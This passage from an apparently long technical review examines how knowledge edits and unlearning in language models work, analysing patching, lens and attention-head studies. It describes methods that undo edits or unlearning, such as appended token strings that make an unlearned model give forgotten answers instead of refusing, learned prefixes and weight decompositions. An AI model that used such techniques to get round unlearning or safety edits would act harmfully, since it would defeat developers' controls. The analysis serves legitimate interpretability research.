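A lens can also miss information that the model uses. *MicroLens* gives an example from Gemma-3-4B-it, with prompts that ask for a word's opposite or its French translation. Replacing the word's whole hidden state with that of a different word from another prompt changed the answer to fit the different word in 80 to 88 per cent of cases, so the state contained the word. But the J-lens, or Jacobian lens, ranked the word only about 200th at its own token in layer 4 of 34. Replacing the word along its J-lens direction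 changed at most 1 per cent of the answers.

Words with many dictionary senses had the worst ranks. The J-lens averages over many contexts, which may blur words whose meaning depends on context. Names keep the same meaning across contexts and are easier to read. Old answers in editing experiments are often names, which helps, but an edit may not leave them in a form that a lens can decode.

### One word, readable in two places

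The same study shows that a word can be equally readable at two tokens but have different effects at each. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". "Texas" is readable with the J-lens at "Dallas" and, from layer 23, at the last token.

To test whether the model used these readings, the experimenters swapped one word for another:

h′ = h − (h · d_o) d_o + s |h · d_o| d_n

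Here h is the hidden state, d_o and d_n are the directions for the old and the new word, and s is the strength of the replacement. The second term removes "Texas" and the third adds "California", leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. At the city token, the swap produced the new state's capital, such as Sacramento, for 92 per cent of 40 pairs of American cities. It worked for 98 per cent of pairs of cities elsewhere, where the intermediate step is a country. At the last token, the same swap redirected the answer for at most 8 per cent of the American pairs and 22 per cent of the others at any layer. Random changes of the same size never worked.

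Copying the last token's whole hidden state did change the answer from layer 25 onwards, but not because the model read "Texas" from that state and looked up the capital. For the cities outside America, the capital often became readable no later than the country, which suggests that the model had memorised some pairs of city and capital and skipped the step of identifying the country.

On the Dallas question, the swap at the last token made the model answer "California", so the word influenced the output without being used to find a capital. This matters for edited models because anything written at the last token can pass along the residual stream to the output. In other *MicroLens* experiments, adding a word's output direction at the last token made the model produce that word for at least 90 per cent of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards.

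Removing the "Seattle" direction from the last token's hidden state in a prompt about an edited fact would almost automatically lower the score of "Seattle" and slightly raise the probability of "Paris". A more informative test would check whether the score of "Paris" rises relative to that of an unrelated city, or whether the answer to a further question changes, such as which state the Space Needle is in.

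### Patching two tokens in an edited model

Xie and colleagues studied what they call superficial editing, in which certain prompts make an edited model return to the old answer. In their example, an edit changes the model's answer for the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but returns to Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

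They used three kinds of prefix: a question like this one, the old answer repeated several times, and a summary of up to three sentences from the old answer's Wikipedia page. They selected facts that the unedited model knew, edited them with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and then kept the cases in which a prefix brought back the old answer. In these CounterFact cases, Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME gave the old answer 38 per cent of the time after a question, 62 per cent after repetition and 55 per cent after a Wikipedia summary. The rates for ROME are below 100 per cent because the set includes cases that reverted under any of the three editing methods.

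They used activation patching within the edited model to find where the old answer came from. They copied one hidden state at a time from a run with the prefix into a run on the plain prompt.

Copying at the last subject token had its effect in the earlier layers, mostly by lowering the probability of the new answer. Xie and colleagues considered whether the prefix strengthened the old answer at this token or prevented the new one from building up. The logit lens results supported the second explanation. Between about layers 5 and 15, the new answer was less probable with the prefix than without it, but still ranked above the old answer.

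A prefix changes the subject's key, which could weaken what the edit writes and produce the same pattern. Xie and colleagues did not measure the strength of the write, so we don't know how much of the loss it explains. The old answer's low rank is also weak evidence that little of it was present, because correct answers rank low at this token even in unedited models.

Copying the hidden state of the prompt's last token from the prefixed run made the old answer more probable than the new one in the later layers, but had little effect in earlier layers. The effect at the final layer was guaranteed, because the model computes its output from that state. The weak effect in earlier layers is more informative because it shows that the information that reversed the answer reached the last token late.

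### The late attention heads

Only attention can bring information from other tokens to the last one, but an MLP could have recalled the old answer from information already at that token. Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to the input and output of each attention and MLP block. The old answer was always less probable in an MLP's output than in its input, but in some late attention blocks it was much more probable in the output. When they set the output of such blocks to zero in the prefixed run and repeated the patching, the old answer no longer overtook the new one.

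The researchers then looked at individual attention heads, each of which multiplies the information it has gathered, x, by its own part of the output matrix, W_O. They applied the logit lens to each head's product, W_O x, to get the probability of the old answer, and selected the heads for which it exceeded 0.1. They then set those heads' outputs to zero and ran the prefixed prompts again. The table gives the average probability of each answer, in per cent, before and after this change.

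| Model | Edit | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 57.2 → 35.6 | 16.5 → 20.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 56.9 → 37.4 | 15.7 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 57.8 → 36.5 | 11.8 → 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 57.5 → 32.4 | 12.2 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 55.7 → 40.0 | 14.0 → 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 55.0 → 37.3 | 13.8 → 22.2 |

The old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points, so the heads clearly contribute to it, but it remained more probable than the new answer on average in all six settings. In Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell by 21.6 points and the new one's rose by only 4.2, so most of the lost probability went to other words.

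This may have happened because the threshold of 0.1 missed heads that make smaller contributions, or because other components compensated for the removed heads. The prefix had also weakened the new answer at the last subject token, and removing late heads cannot repair that. Setting a head to zero removes everything it contributes, including information that may help the model predict a president or a city at all. Xie and colleagues report no comparison with removing an equal number of random heads from the same layers, so part of the drop could be general damage.

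### Singular vectors and unlearning

Xie and colleagues next looked for the old answer inside the heads. Singular value decomposition splits a head's output matrix into separate directions, so that its contribution becomes a weighted sum:

W_O x = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ, with λᵢ = σᵢvᵢᵀx

The vectors uᵢ are the left singular vectors, which are the directions in which the head can write. The weights λᵢ depend on the input x, while σᵢ and vᵢ come from the matrix. For each prompt, the researchers removed one direction at a time and measured how much the lens probability of the old answer fell. They kept the 5 or 10 per cent of directions with the largest effect and decoded their sum.

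After ROME edits to Llama-3-8B, the top 5 per cent of directions in one layer-27 head placed the old answer among the five most probable tokens in 64 per cent of cases, and the new answer in fewer than 5 per cent. In other heads, the figure for the old answer ranged from 6 to 63 per cent. The contrast between old and new is partly circular, because the researchers chose these directions for supporting the old answer. If they had chosen directions that support the new answer, the gap would surely have been smaller and might have reversed.

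The causal test avoids this problem. Removing the top 10 per cent of directions during the prefixed run lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4 to 48.6 per cent in the same model and raised the new answer's from 16.1 to 22.7 per cent. With the other models and MEMIT, the old answer's probability fell by 8 to 13 points. These changes are smaller than those from removing whole heads. In Llama-3-8B, however, more of the lost probability went to the new answer, perhaps because the intervention did less damage.

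What remains of the old answer may come from other directions in the same heads or from elsewhere in the model. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* makes the general point that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. If the same information also lies along a second direction, the model can go on using it. Researchers should therefore train a new probe after the ablation to check whether the information can still be decoded.

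Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in unlearning, which aims to make a model forget information without giving it a new answer. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget 50 targets by gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less probable. They then used an automatic search to find strings of tokens that, added to the end of a question, made the model give the forgotten answer instead of refusing. The search left them with 50 test cases about 26 targets. Late attention heads again contributed the old answer, though the researchers lowered the selection threshold from 0.1 to 0.02. Removing the top 5 per cent of singular vectors reduced the old answer's average probability from 54.0 to 35.1 per cent, and removing the top 10 per cent reduced it to 29.0 per cent.

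### Did the heads recall the answer or copy it?

All three prefixes in the editing experiments contain the old answer. A head that outputs "Seattle" after a summary of Seattle may have retrieved the Space Needle's location or copied the city's name from the summary. In either case, the logit lens would show "Seattle", and removing the head would lower that word's probability.

Language models do copy in this way, even when it makes no sense. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that any token in the prompt receives a higher score later on, an effect called contextual entrainment. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single random word in front of a question raised that word's score as an answer by 4.0 on average. A true statement about another subject raised the score of that statement's answer by 4.1 when it concerned the same relation as the question and by 4.9 when it concerned a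 different one.

Niu and colleagues also found attention heads that produce the effect. For questions about capital cities, they set 36 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero. The misleading city from the prompt fell from an average rank of about 38 to about 1,290, fairly close to its rank of 1,757 when the prompt didn't mention it. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) observed similar copying of whole sentences in 26 models and traced it to 2 to 4 per cent of heads. The copying was weaker in larger models.

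Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, produced nearly the same pattern as in the edited models without any edit. They used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". Across 19 kinds of relation, the first sentence reduced the correct answer's lead over the misleading one by an average of 3.9 in score. Setting 80 heads to zero in Llama-3.1-8B raised the lead by about 1.5 times the loss. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the heads stored Tokyo as the capital of China. Recall therefore can't be established just by showing that a head promotes a word from the prefix and that removing the head favours the other answer.

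Copying could reverse an edit if it raised the old answer's score by more than the new answer's lead. Suppose the edited model gives "Paris" a probability of 95 per cent and "Seattle" 3 per cent. Their scores differ by the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.03, or about 3.5. If the prefix raises the score of "Seattle" by 4 and leaves that of "Paris" unchanged, "Seattle" becomes the more likely answer. If "Seattle" starts at only 0.1 per cent, the difference is about 6.9, and the same increase leaves "Paris" ahead.

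Copying might thus complete a reversal that also depends on something else, such as a remnant of the old association that keeps "Seattle" in second place. By itself, copying is probably too weak to restore an old answer that starts far behind. When Niu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, the misleading answer from a related sentence reached an average probability of only 3 per cent, while the old answers in the edited models reached about 57 per cent. But Xie and colleagues had selected cases that reverted, and their prefixes often repeated the old answer, which may strengthen copying.

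Looking at where attention heads attend would not show whether an edited model still uses the old answer. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) studied GPT-2 on prompts that state a false answer before asking for the fact. The heads that promoted the false answer attended to it in the prompt, as copying requires, but the heads that supported the true answer mostly attended to the same token.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) could separate "memory heads" from "in-context heads" because the memorised answer and the answer in the prompt were different words. With the prefixes in the editing study, both answers are "Seattle", so this method cannot distinguish recall from copying.

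Xie and colleagues do not control for copying in their editing experiments. Copying is somewhat less of a concern in the unlearning results, because an automatically found string need not contain the answer. However, the paper doesn't report whether any of the strings did, and the search targeted a known answer, so it could have supplied the information in some other form.

### Prefixes that only hint at the old answer

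*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) kept the correct answers out of the text it placed before its questions to prevent trivial copying, which shows that this simple precaution is practical. Such prefixes can also bring out an old answer. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a test set called CHED that puts a sentence before each edited CounterFact prompt. Some of these sentences name the old answer, while others contain only a related word, such as "iPhone" when an edit has moved Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon.

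After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 90.9 per cent succeeded without a prefix. Success fell to 72.7 per cent with a hint and to 46.4 per cent when the prefix named the old answer. The hint word alone had nearly the same effect as a full sentence. Copying the old answer can't explain the failures after a hint, because the hint doesn't contain that answer.

These failures may not all be old answers. Park and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new answer and never mention the old one. An output that mentions neither answer fails, and so does one that gives the new answer first and mentions the old one later. This rule may especially exaggerate the effect of naming the old answer, since a text about Apple is likely to mention Apple again.

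Replacing the hints with random words tests whether the hints' meaning matters. This comparison covered only the next 10 tokens. MEMIT succeeded in 86.5 per cent of cases with hints about the old answer and 88.2 per cent with random words. When the prefix came from the user in a chat, the figures were 73.9 and 85.2 per cent. At least in the chat format, the hints' association with the old answer weakened the edit, so the effect was not due only to the extra text.

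*SUIT* also reports results on CHED, where naming the old answer in the prefix did no more harm than hinting at it. MEMIT scored 73.6 per cent when the prefix named the old answer and 70.4 per cent when it gave a hint, while AlphaEdit scored 88.6 and 87.9 per cent. If copying were the main cause of failure, naming the answer should have led to lower scores than hinting at it. The disagreement with Park and colleagues may come from differences in scoring, so it would help to test both kinds of prefix on the same edits and record how often the old answer becomes the top prediction.

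### How to separate copying from recall

The simplest missing control would put another city in the prefix. One would repeat "Seattle" in front of the Space Needle prompt, then do the same with "Denver", and compare how much each city gains:

E = [s(Seattle | Seattle prefix) − s(Seattle | no prefix)] − [s(Denver | Denver prefix) − s(Denver | no prefix)]

Here s is the city's score relative to a third city that neither prefix mentions, such as Boston. If E is close to zero, the prefix helps the old answer no more than it helps any other city. "Seattle" might still overtake "Paris" because its score started closer, but the prefix would not have revived a specific memory. A clearly positive E would suggest recall. Repetition suits this test better than a Wikipedia summary, because a summary of Seattle might mention the Space Needle.

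A second comparison could use an invented landmark. One could edit the model to place a fictional tower in Paris, check that the edit is as strong as the one for the Space Needle, and put "Seattle" in front of the prompt. The model has no old answer for this tower, so any rise in the probability of "Seattle" would come from the prefix.

The same comparisons could be made for the heads that Xie and colleagues identified, by removing them when the prefix only hints at the old answer. If "Seattle" then becomes less likely, the heads were not merely copying the word from the prompt. Another test could block these heads from attending to "Seattle" in the original prefixes while leaving their attention to "Space Needle" intact. If they still promote "Seattle", they probably obtained it from the subject, although another token could have carried the copied word to them.

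Even clear evidence of recall would apply only to prompts with a prefix. As Holmov and colleagues point out, the study by Xie and colleagues examines why edits fail, not what makes them succeed. It does not test whether the late heads use the old answer when the edited model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt. To test this, one would remove the same heads without any prefix and compare the scores of "Paris" and "Seattle" with those of unrelated cities such as Denver and Boston. If the removal lowered the score of "Seattle" relative to those cities, but not that of "Paris", the heads would have been supporting the old answer even without a prefix.

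## If the old answer can be brought back, was it only suppressed?

The prefixes that Xie and colleagues used to reverse edits contained the old answer, so the model could have copied it. A tool trained on some edited facts and tested on others would be more convincing, because it could not contain the answers it brings back. Suppose the tool has learned from a thousand edits, none about Marie Curie, and someone has edited the model to say that she discovered krypton. If the tool makes the model answer "radium" again, the link between Curie and radium must have come from the model.

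Held-out facts do not rule out guessing, however, since a tool could make the commonest answers more probable for every subject. The risk depends on the score. Some studies count a success when the old answer becomes more probable than the new one, and a model that had lost the fact completely would pass this test about half the time. If a tool restores a share q of the facts and the rest are coin flips, the observed rate is

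a = q + (1 − q)/2, so q = 2a − 1

If facts that were not restored still pass the test by chance half the time, an observed rate of 80 per cent would correspond to 60 per cent of facts restored. A chance match with the unedited model's top prediction is much less likely, because that prediction could be any token in the vocabulary.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues tested whether a single change to the edited matrix could reverse many different edits. Their tool is a binary mask K, a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix W′. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps a weight where K is 1 and sets it to zero where K is 0. A zero therefore deletes the whole weight, including the part that was there before the edit. Training minimises

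L = β · L_KL + max(0, L_sparsity − 0.10) + max(0, L_restoration + 3)

where

- L_KL measures how far the masked model's predictions depart from the unedited model's, and β is its weight;
- L_sparsity is the share of weights that the mask deletes;
- L_restoration is −[log P(o | x) − log P(o* | x)], with P the masked model's probabilities for the prompt x.

The second term penalises masks that delete more than 10 per cent of the matrix. The third term becomes zero once the old answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one.

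For ROME, they made 3,000 separate edits from ten CounterFact relations. They trained one mask, switching between the 3,000 edited matrices, so the mask had to rely on something the edits share. They tested it on 1,700 other edits from the same relations. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts together, trained the mask on the highest edited layer, and tested it on 1,000 different facts. The table gives the results on the test facts, in per cent.

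| Model and edit | Weights deleted | Old answer beats new answer | Top prediction matches unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, ROME | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, MEMIT | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Without the mask, the old answer beat the new one in at most 7.2 per cent of cases, and the top prediction matched in at most 14.4 per cent. If the old answer wins half the time by chance when a fact is not restored, a preference score of 82 per cent means that 64 per cent of facts were restored, and a score of 68 per cent means that 36 per cent were. But even complete reversal would score below 100 per cent, because an unedited model does not always prefer the old answer. In Meng and colleagues' CounterFact test, unedited GPT-2 XL preferred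 it in about 78 per cent of records. Holmov and colleagues do not report this rate for their own sample, so it is unclear how far their masks fall short of complete reversal.

They also applied the ROME masks to 1,000 edits from ten relations that the training had not covered. The old answer beat the new one in 77 per cent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in LLaMA-3.2. Knowing which answers are common for a relation evidently contributed little to the GPT-2 XL result. The LLaMA-3.2 result is only nine percentage points above chance.

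### Which weights does the mask delete?

In GPT-2 XL, the mask mostly deletes weights that the edit changed little. The average change at the deleted positions was a tenth of the average over the whole matrix, and only 18 per cent of the deleted weights had received a large update. The deletions cluster in a few of the layer's 1,600 output dimensions, one of which lost 74.6 per cent of its weights.

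The effect on the layer's output is easier to see in the form

(W′ ⊙ K)k = W′k − (W′ ⊙ (1 − K))k

where ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The last term is a correction vector, which the mask assembles largely from weights that were already there. Averaged over 1,000 edits, the hidden states of the edited models departed from their original values in the most heavily pruned dimensions, and the mask moved them back. This is fair evidence that different ROME edits have a component in common.

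Whether a random mask would also work is an open question. The appendix compares the learned mask with several simple pruning rules, but not with random deletion:

- Deleting the 30 per cent of weights that the edit changed most reversed over 90 per cent of the edits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2.
- Deleting the largest weights in the edited matrix, whether or not the edit had changed them, required about 40 per cent of the matrix in GPT-2 XL and 50 per cent in LLaMA-3.2.
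- Rules that delete whole columns had to remove 90 to 100 per cent of the matrix to reverse 90 per cent of the edits.

The learned mask changes far fewer weights than any of these. But the rule based on weight size still reverses most edits without using any information about the edits or the old answers. With this rule, setting the chosen weights to zero worked much better than restoring their pre-edit values, which would be strange if the old answer had to come from the edited matrix.

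In the extreme case, a mask deletes the entire matrix that ROME edited. The edited and unedited models then become identical, since they differ nowhere else. If the old answer survives this deletion, the unedited model can produce it without that matrix, as Hase and colleagues' results also suggested. To show that the learned mask specifically targets edits, one would compare it with random masks that delete the same number of weights, equally concentrated in particular dimensions.

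Holmov and colleagues also tried to make new ROME edits while the mask was active. The success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, and the drop was similar across relations. They conclude that successful edits need the weights the mask deletes, and that ROME cannot bypass them.

But ROME calculates the new matrix from a formula, so it does not search for a workaround. The paper does not specify whether the formula took the mask into account. If it did not, W′ stops returning v* for the subject's key once the mask deletes some of the matrix's entries, and the experiment largely repeats the reversal test. A method designed for the masked matrix might fit the same edit into the remaining 90 per cent of the weights. Here too, a random mask would have been a useful control.

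### Does the edit capture later attention?

Holmov and colleagues attribute their results to what they call overattention. On this account, the edited layer adds an unusually strong signal to the residual stream, and later attention heads concentrate on it. The original fact remains encoded but no longer reaches the output. The mask works because it removes the strong signal.

As evidence, they use the logit lens to break down an answer's score into the contributions of each attention and MLP block. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP at the edited layer contributed 4.55 to the score after a ROME edit, compared with 0.13 in the unedited model. Attention's contributions then rose sharply in the layers above. In LLaMA-3.2, this rise came later, at layers 19 to 21. The contributions of the MLPs above the edit followed a broadly similar pattern for edited and original facts. They conclude from this that these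 MLPs continue to process the original knowledge.

That conclusion depends on which answer each curve tracks. The paper compares the output probability of the old answer in the unedited model with that of the new answer in the edited model. If the ROME curves do the same, their similarity means later MLPs support "krypton" after the edit about as much as they supported "radium" before it. In that case, they might no longer support "radium" at all.

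The MEMIT curves in the appendix do track the old answer in the edited model, and in GPT-2 XL the edited layers contributed more to that answer than they did before the edit. This would make sense if a vector that makes one chemical element more likely as an answer also makes others more likely, as Patil and colleagues' results with false answers suggested. Measuring the same contribution for a third element, such as helium, would show whether the increase is specific to the old answer.

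Another problem is that an attention head's contribution doesn't measure how much the head attends to each token. Even a head that attends to the same tokens as before passes on what the edit wrote, so a strong edit will produce large attention contributions whether or not attention shifts. Holmov and colleagues measured these contributions, not the share of attention that each token receives, though they cite earlier work that found excessive attention scores on edited subjects and identified them as a cause of errors on unrelated facts. To show that edits succeed because attention shifts, one would need to hold the shares at their unedited values and check whether the model still gives the new answer.

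The mask cannot settle this, because it removes the signal at its source. The signal's later effects disappear whether attention heads attended to it more or passed on more of it. Restoring the original weights would do the same.

The LLaMA-3.2 figures also need checking. The paper reports a mean probability of 0.0025 per cent for the original answers before editing and 0.02 per cent for the new answers after ROME. At that level the model would almost never give the new answer, so the edit would have hardly worked. One possible reason for such low figures is that the wrong token was measured, such as a name without the space in front of it. This error would also affect the LLaMA curves and preference scores, but not the comparison of top predictions, which does not require choosing a token for the old answer.

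### A prefix that leaves the weights alone

A mask changes the model, so its success leaves open whether the edited model can give the old answer as it stands. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, addressed this with a method called MEMENTO. It learns a prefix of 16 vectors, which take the place of word embeddings in front of the prompt, and leaves every weight as the edit made it. The loss is

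L = L_rec + L_pref + 0.1 · L_flu + L_dist

L_rec falls as the old answer becomes more probable, and L_pref falls as the old answer's lead over the new one grows. L_flu penalises changes to the model's predictions on unrelated text. L_dist penalises differences between the model's predictions and those of the unedited model. The method needs the unedited model only during training.

They trained the prefix on 1,000 edited CounterFact facts and tested it on 1,000 others. The tests covered GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, each edited with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and three related methods. On average, the prefix restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80 per cent of the held-out facts, ranging from 72 to 86 per cent. Holmov and colleagues' mask averaged about 73 per cent in the same tests. Prefixes trained on one editing method worked almost as well on the others, at about 79 per cent.

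A second version replaces the 16 vectors with 16 ordinary text tokens, so a user can type the prefix into any interface. It restored 49 per cent of the predictions on average.

The prefix is very unlikely to have contained the missing answers, because it is the same for every question and was not trained on the test facts. Even a prefix of a single vector restored 54 to 58 per cent of the predictions after MEMIT edits. Recovery also depends little on copying the unedited model's predictions, since removing L_dist from the training lowered recovery by at most 4.5 percentage points and slightly raised it in GPT-2 XL. That term mainly limited damage to ordinary text.

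But a restored prediction may not be a restored fact, because the score compares the first token with whatever the unedited model would have predicted, right or wrong. In a separate test, only 21.1 per cent of the unedited models' continuations began with the correct answer. If the held-out facts were similar, most of the restored predictions were other words, such as "the". In those cases the edit no longer controlled the output, but no old answer returned as the top prediction.

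### Does the prefix revive the fact or avoid the edit?

Baser and colleagues measured how the prefix affects the edit write in models edited with MEMIT. They found that the prefix changes the subject's key, which reduced the edit write by 82 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 87 per cent in GPT-J and 64 per cent in Llama 3.

The write fell by a similar amount for the facts that the prefix failed to restore, so a weaker write is evidently not enough for recovery, though it may be necessary.

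The failures may be prompts on which the prefix also changes the unedited model's top prediction. Without a prefix, the final hidden states at the last token had cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.68 and 0.66 between the edited and unedited versions of the three models. When both versions received the same prefix, the similarities rose to about 0.99, so the edit made very little difference to what the model computed. One could test this explanation by checking whether the prefix changes the unedited model's prediction on the same facts.

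The logit lens showed the old answer gaining probability at about the same depth as in the unedited model. By the final layer it was more probable than in the unedited model without a prefix, so the prefix does more than cancel the edit.

Tests on unedited models give similar evidence. When Baser and colleagues gave them the prefixes, the share of answers that another language model judged correct rose from 35.8 to 55.1 per cent. By a stricter count, which requires the continuation to begin with the standard form of the answer, the share rose from 21.1 to 50.9 per cent. The strict count was 59 per cent of the lenient one without the prefix and 92 per cent with it. Much of the gain in the strict count must therefore come from making the model name the answer at once instead of beginning with something else. The increase in the lenient count suggests that the prefix also helps with facts that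 the model does not normally produce.

Part of the recovery after editing may come from this general effect. CounterFact's old answers are true and its new ones false, so anything that makes a model more accurate favours the old answers. Testing the prefix on edits that correct a model's mistakes would separate this effect from a return to earlier behaviour, because the old answers would be wrong. If the prefix brought back the mistakes, it would be restoring the model's earlier behaviour, not just making it more accurate. The masks of Holmov and colleagues do not raise this concern, because they usually lowered accuracy in unedited models.

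The results on unedited models also fit poorly with the recovery rates. In Llama 3, the prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the strict count from 29.1 to 71.8 per cent, so it must usually have changed the first token. Yet for 84 per cent of the held-out facts, the edited model with this prefix predicted the same first token as the unedited model without it. The two tests may have used different facts, or the prefix may affect edited and unedited models differently.

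Baser and colleagues caution that recovering the old answer does not show that the earlier knowledge remains intact in a particular internal representation. They add that their measurements do not establish a causal mechanism, and that the logit lens cannot show that the recovered answer comes from the original computation.

### The same text in different tokens

The old answer can also be recovered without a trained prefix. A model normally receives a text divided into tokens in one standard way, but other divisions spell out exactly the same text. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested these alternative tokenisations on five models with six editing and unlearning methods, and found that 38.6 per cent of the tokenisations brought back the response from before the change.

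The wording and the weights stay the same and nothing is trained, so the answer cannot have come from an outside source. But the percentage is of tokenisations, not facts. Splitting the subject in an unusual way is also likely to produce a different key, which weakens the edit write just as rephrasing the name does. The old answer may return simply because the edit does not cover that form of the input.

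### Removing the edit without the original weights

A user who downloads an edited model usually doesn't have the original weights to put back. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, showed that the edited matrix alone is often enough to undo the edit. They used singular value decomposition to write the matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, ordered from largest to smallest. A ROME update also has rank one, so a large enough one may appear as one of the first parts. The maximum cosine similarity between the first part and the update was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL and 0.77 in GPT-J, but only 0.20 in Llama 3, because the update was spread over several parts.

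The reversal method deletes the first few parts and keeps the rest. It needs no training and no information about the edited fact. In a test on 310 ROME edits, it restored the unedited model's next token in up to 94 per cent of cases in GPT-2 XL, 80 per cent in GPT-J and Llama 3, and about 63 per cent in Qwen2.5. These figures are slightly optimistic because they are the best results across different numbers of deleted parts.

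The method removes the new answer more reliably than it restores the old one. In GPT-J, with the setting that gave the 80 per cent, the new answer remained in only 2.3 per cent of cases, so in most of the other failures the model must have given a third response. For example, when asked about Doug Paisley's citizenship, Llama 3 answered Canada before the edit and Belgium after it, but once the edit was reversed it answered the United States, another plausible country.

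AlphaEdit is harder to reverse in this way because it keeps its changes away from the directions that existing facts use most. The best result for single edits was 64 per cent in Llama 3, after deleting 2,162 parts from each edited matrix, and 81 per cent in GPT-2 XL, after deleting 475.

Deleting whole parts can also remove edits that the user wants to keep. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, therefore shrank individual entries within the leading singular vectors. Given a list of the facts to reverse, their method learns how much to shrink each entry. It learns to match the predictions that the same model makes with the leading parts deleted, so it doesn't need the old answers or the original weights.

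Researchers made 100 edits and reversed 50 of them together. With ROME in GPT-2 XL, the model matched the unedited model's prediction for 96 per cent of the facts whose edits were reversed, and kept its edited prediction for 74 per cent of the others. With AlphaEdit in Llama 3, the figures were only 50 and 57 per cent. These tests used rephrased prompts, on which many of the edits were weak even before the reversal. The ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, for example, had left 21 per cent of the predictions unchanged.

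Jiang and colleagues compared their method with a second round of editing, which used AlphaEdit to write the target predictions back into the model. In most settings, this reversed the chosen facts about as well as their method did. A model can therefore return to its old predictions either because someone has removed the edit or because a new edit has overridden it. The output alone does not show which happened, just as it did not show whether the first edit had suppressed the original knowledge or replaced it.

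### What a recovery proves

All the methods above can restore a fact's old answer without being given that answer. If the answer is too specific to guess, the edited model must still contain the information somewhere. This rules out the strongest form of replacement, in which no method could recover the old answer.

Recovering the old answer after a single-layer edit is unsurprising, because the edit leaves most of the model unchanged. Deleting the leading singular components nearly subtracts the update. The practical finding is that someone can do this without knowing the original weights or the edited fact.

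The prefix and the alternative tokenisations show that the edited model can still give its old response without further changes to its weights, so anyone who controls the input can recover that response. But the edit acts only weakly on these inputs, at least with the prefix, where Baser and colleagues measured the write. The old association could be intact for those inputs and still have no effect when the model answers the ordinary prompt.

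None of these methods shows whether the edit's write only supported the new answer or also cancelled the old value, because weakening the whole write reverses both effects.

To tell whether the edit only outweighed the old association or also cancelled support for it, one would need to remove only the support for the new answer. For the Space Needle, one could keep the ordinary prompt and the subject's key, and remove only the part of what the edit writes that favours "Paris". If "Seattle" then rose clearly above "Denver" and "Boston", the old association must have been active but outweighed by the new answer. If "Seattle" rose only after the rest was removed too, the edit had also been cancelling support for it.

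## Does a surviving old answer make an edit less stable?

If an edit only suppresses the old answer, the new answer leads by a limited margin. A later change to the model that shrinks this margin should bring back the old answer rather than a random wrong one. The toy example returned to the old answer once the edit write became weak enough.

The prediction depends on two gaps in the final scores. M is the new answer's lead over the old one, and D is the old answer's lead over the best remaining answer, x:

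M = s(o\*) − s(o) and D = s(o) − s(x)

A later change to the model shifts all these scores. The old answer ranks first if it gains more than M on the new answer without losing more than D to x. If D is large, most failed edits should return to the old answer. If D is close to zero, "Denver" is about as likely as "Seattle" to replace "Paris". An old answer can be easy to read from the middle layers and still have a small D at the output.

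Prompts that mention the old answer are a poor test of an edit's stability, because the prompt itself may supply that answer. Weight changes unrelated to the edited fact are a better test.

### Fine-tuning an edited model

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. They applied up to 10,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They then fine-tuned the models on commonsense questions or on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. They either trained all the weights or used LoRA or DoRA, which train small added matrices and leave the original weights fixed.

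On zsRE, where the new answer has to be the top prediction, many edits failed. LoRA fine-tuning lowered the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 from 93.2 to 50.5 per cent. For 1,000 MEMIT edits, the rate fell from 77.9 to 43.5 per cent in GPT-2 XL, but only from 99.1 to 84.5 per cent in GPT-J.

The abstract gives a lower figure for the worst case, a failure rate of 25.3 per cent after fine-tuning for successful AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J. But the success rate in the same setting fell from 89.8 to 50.0 per cent, so at least 44 per cent of the successful edits must have failed, unless the two figures are based on different definitions of success.

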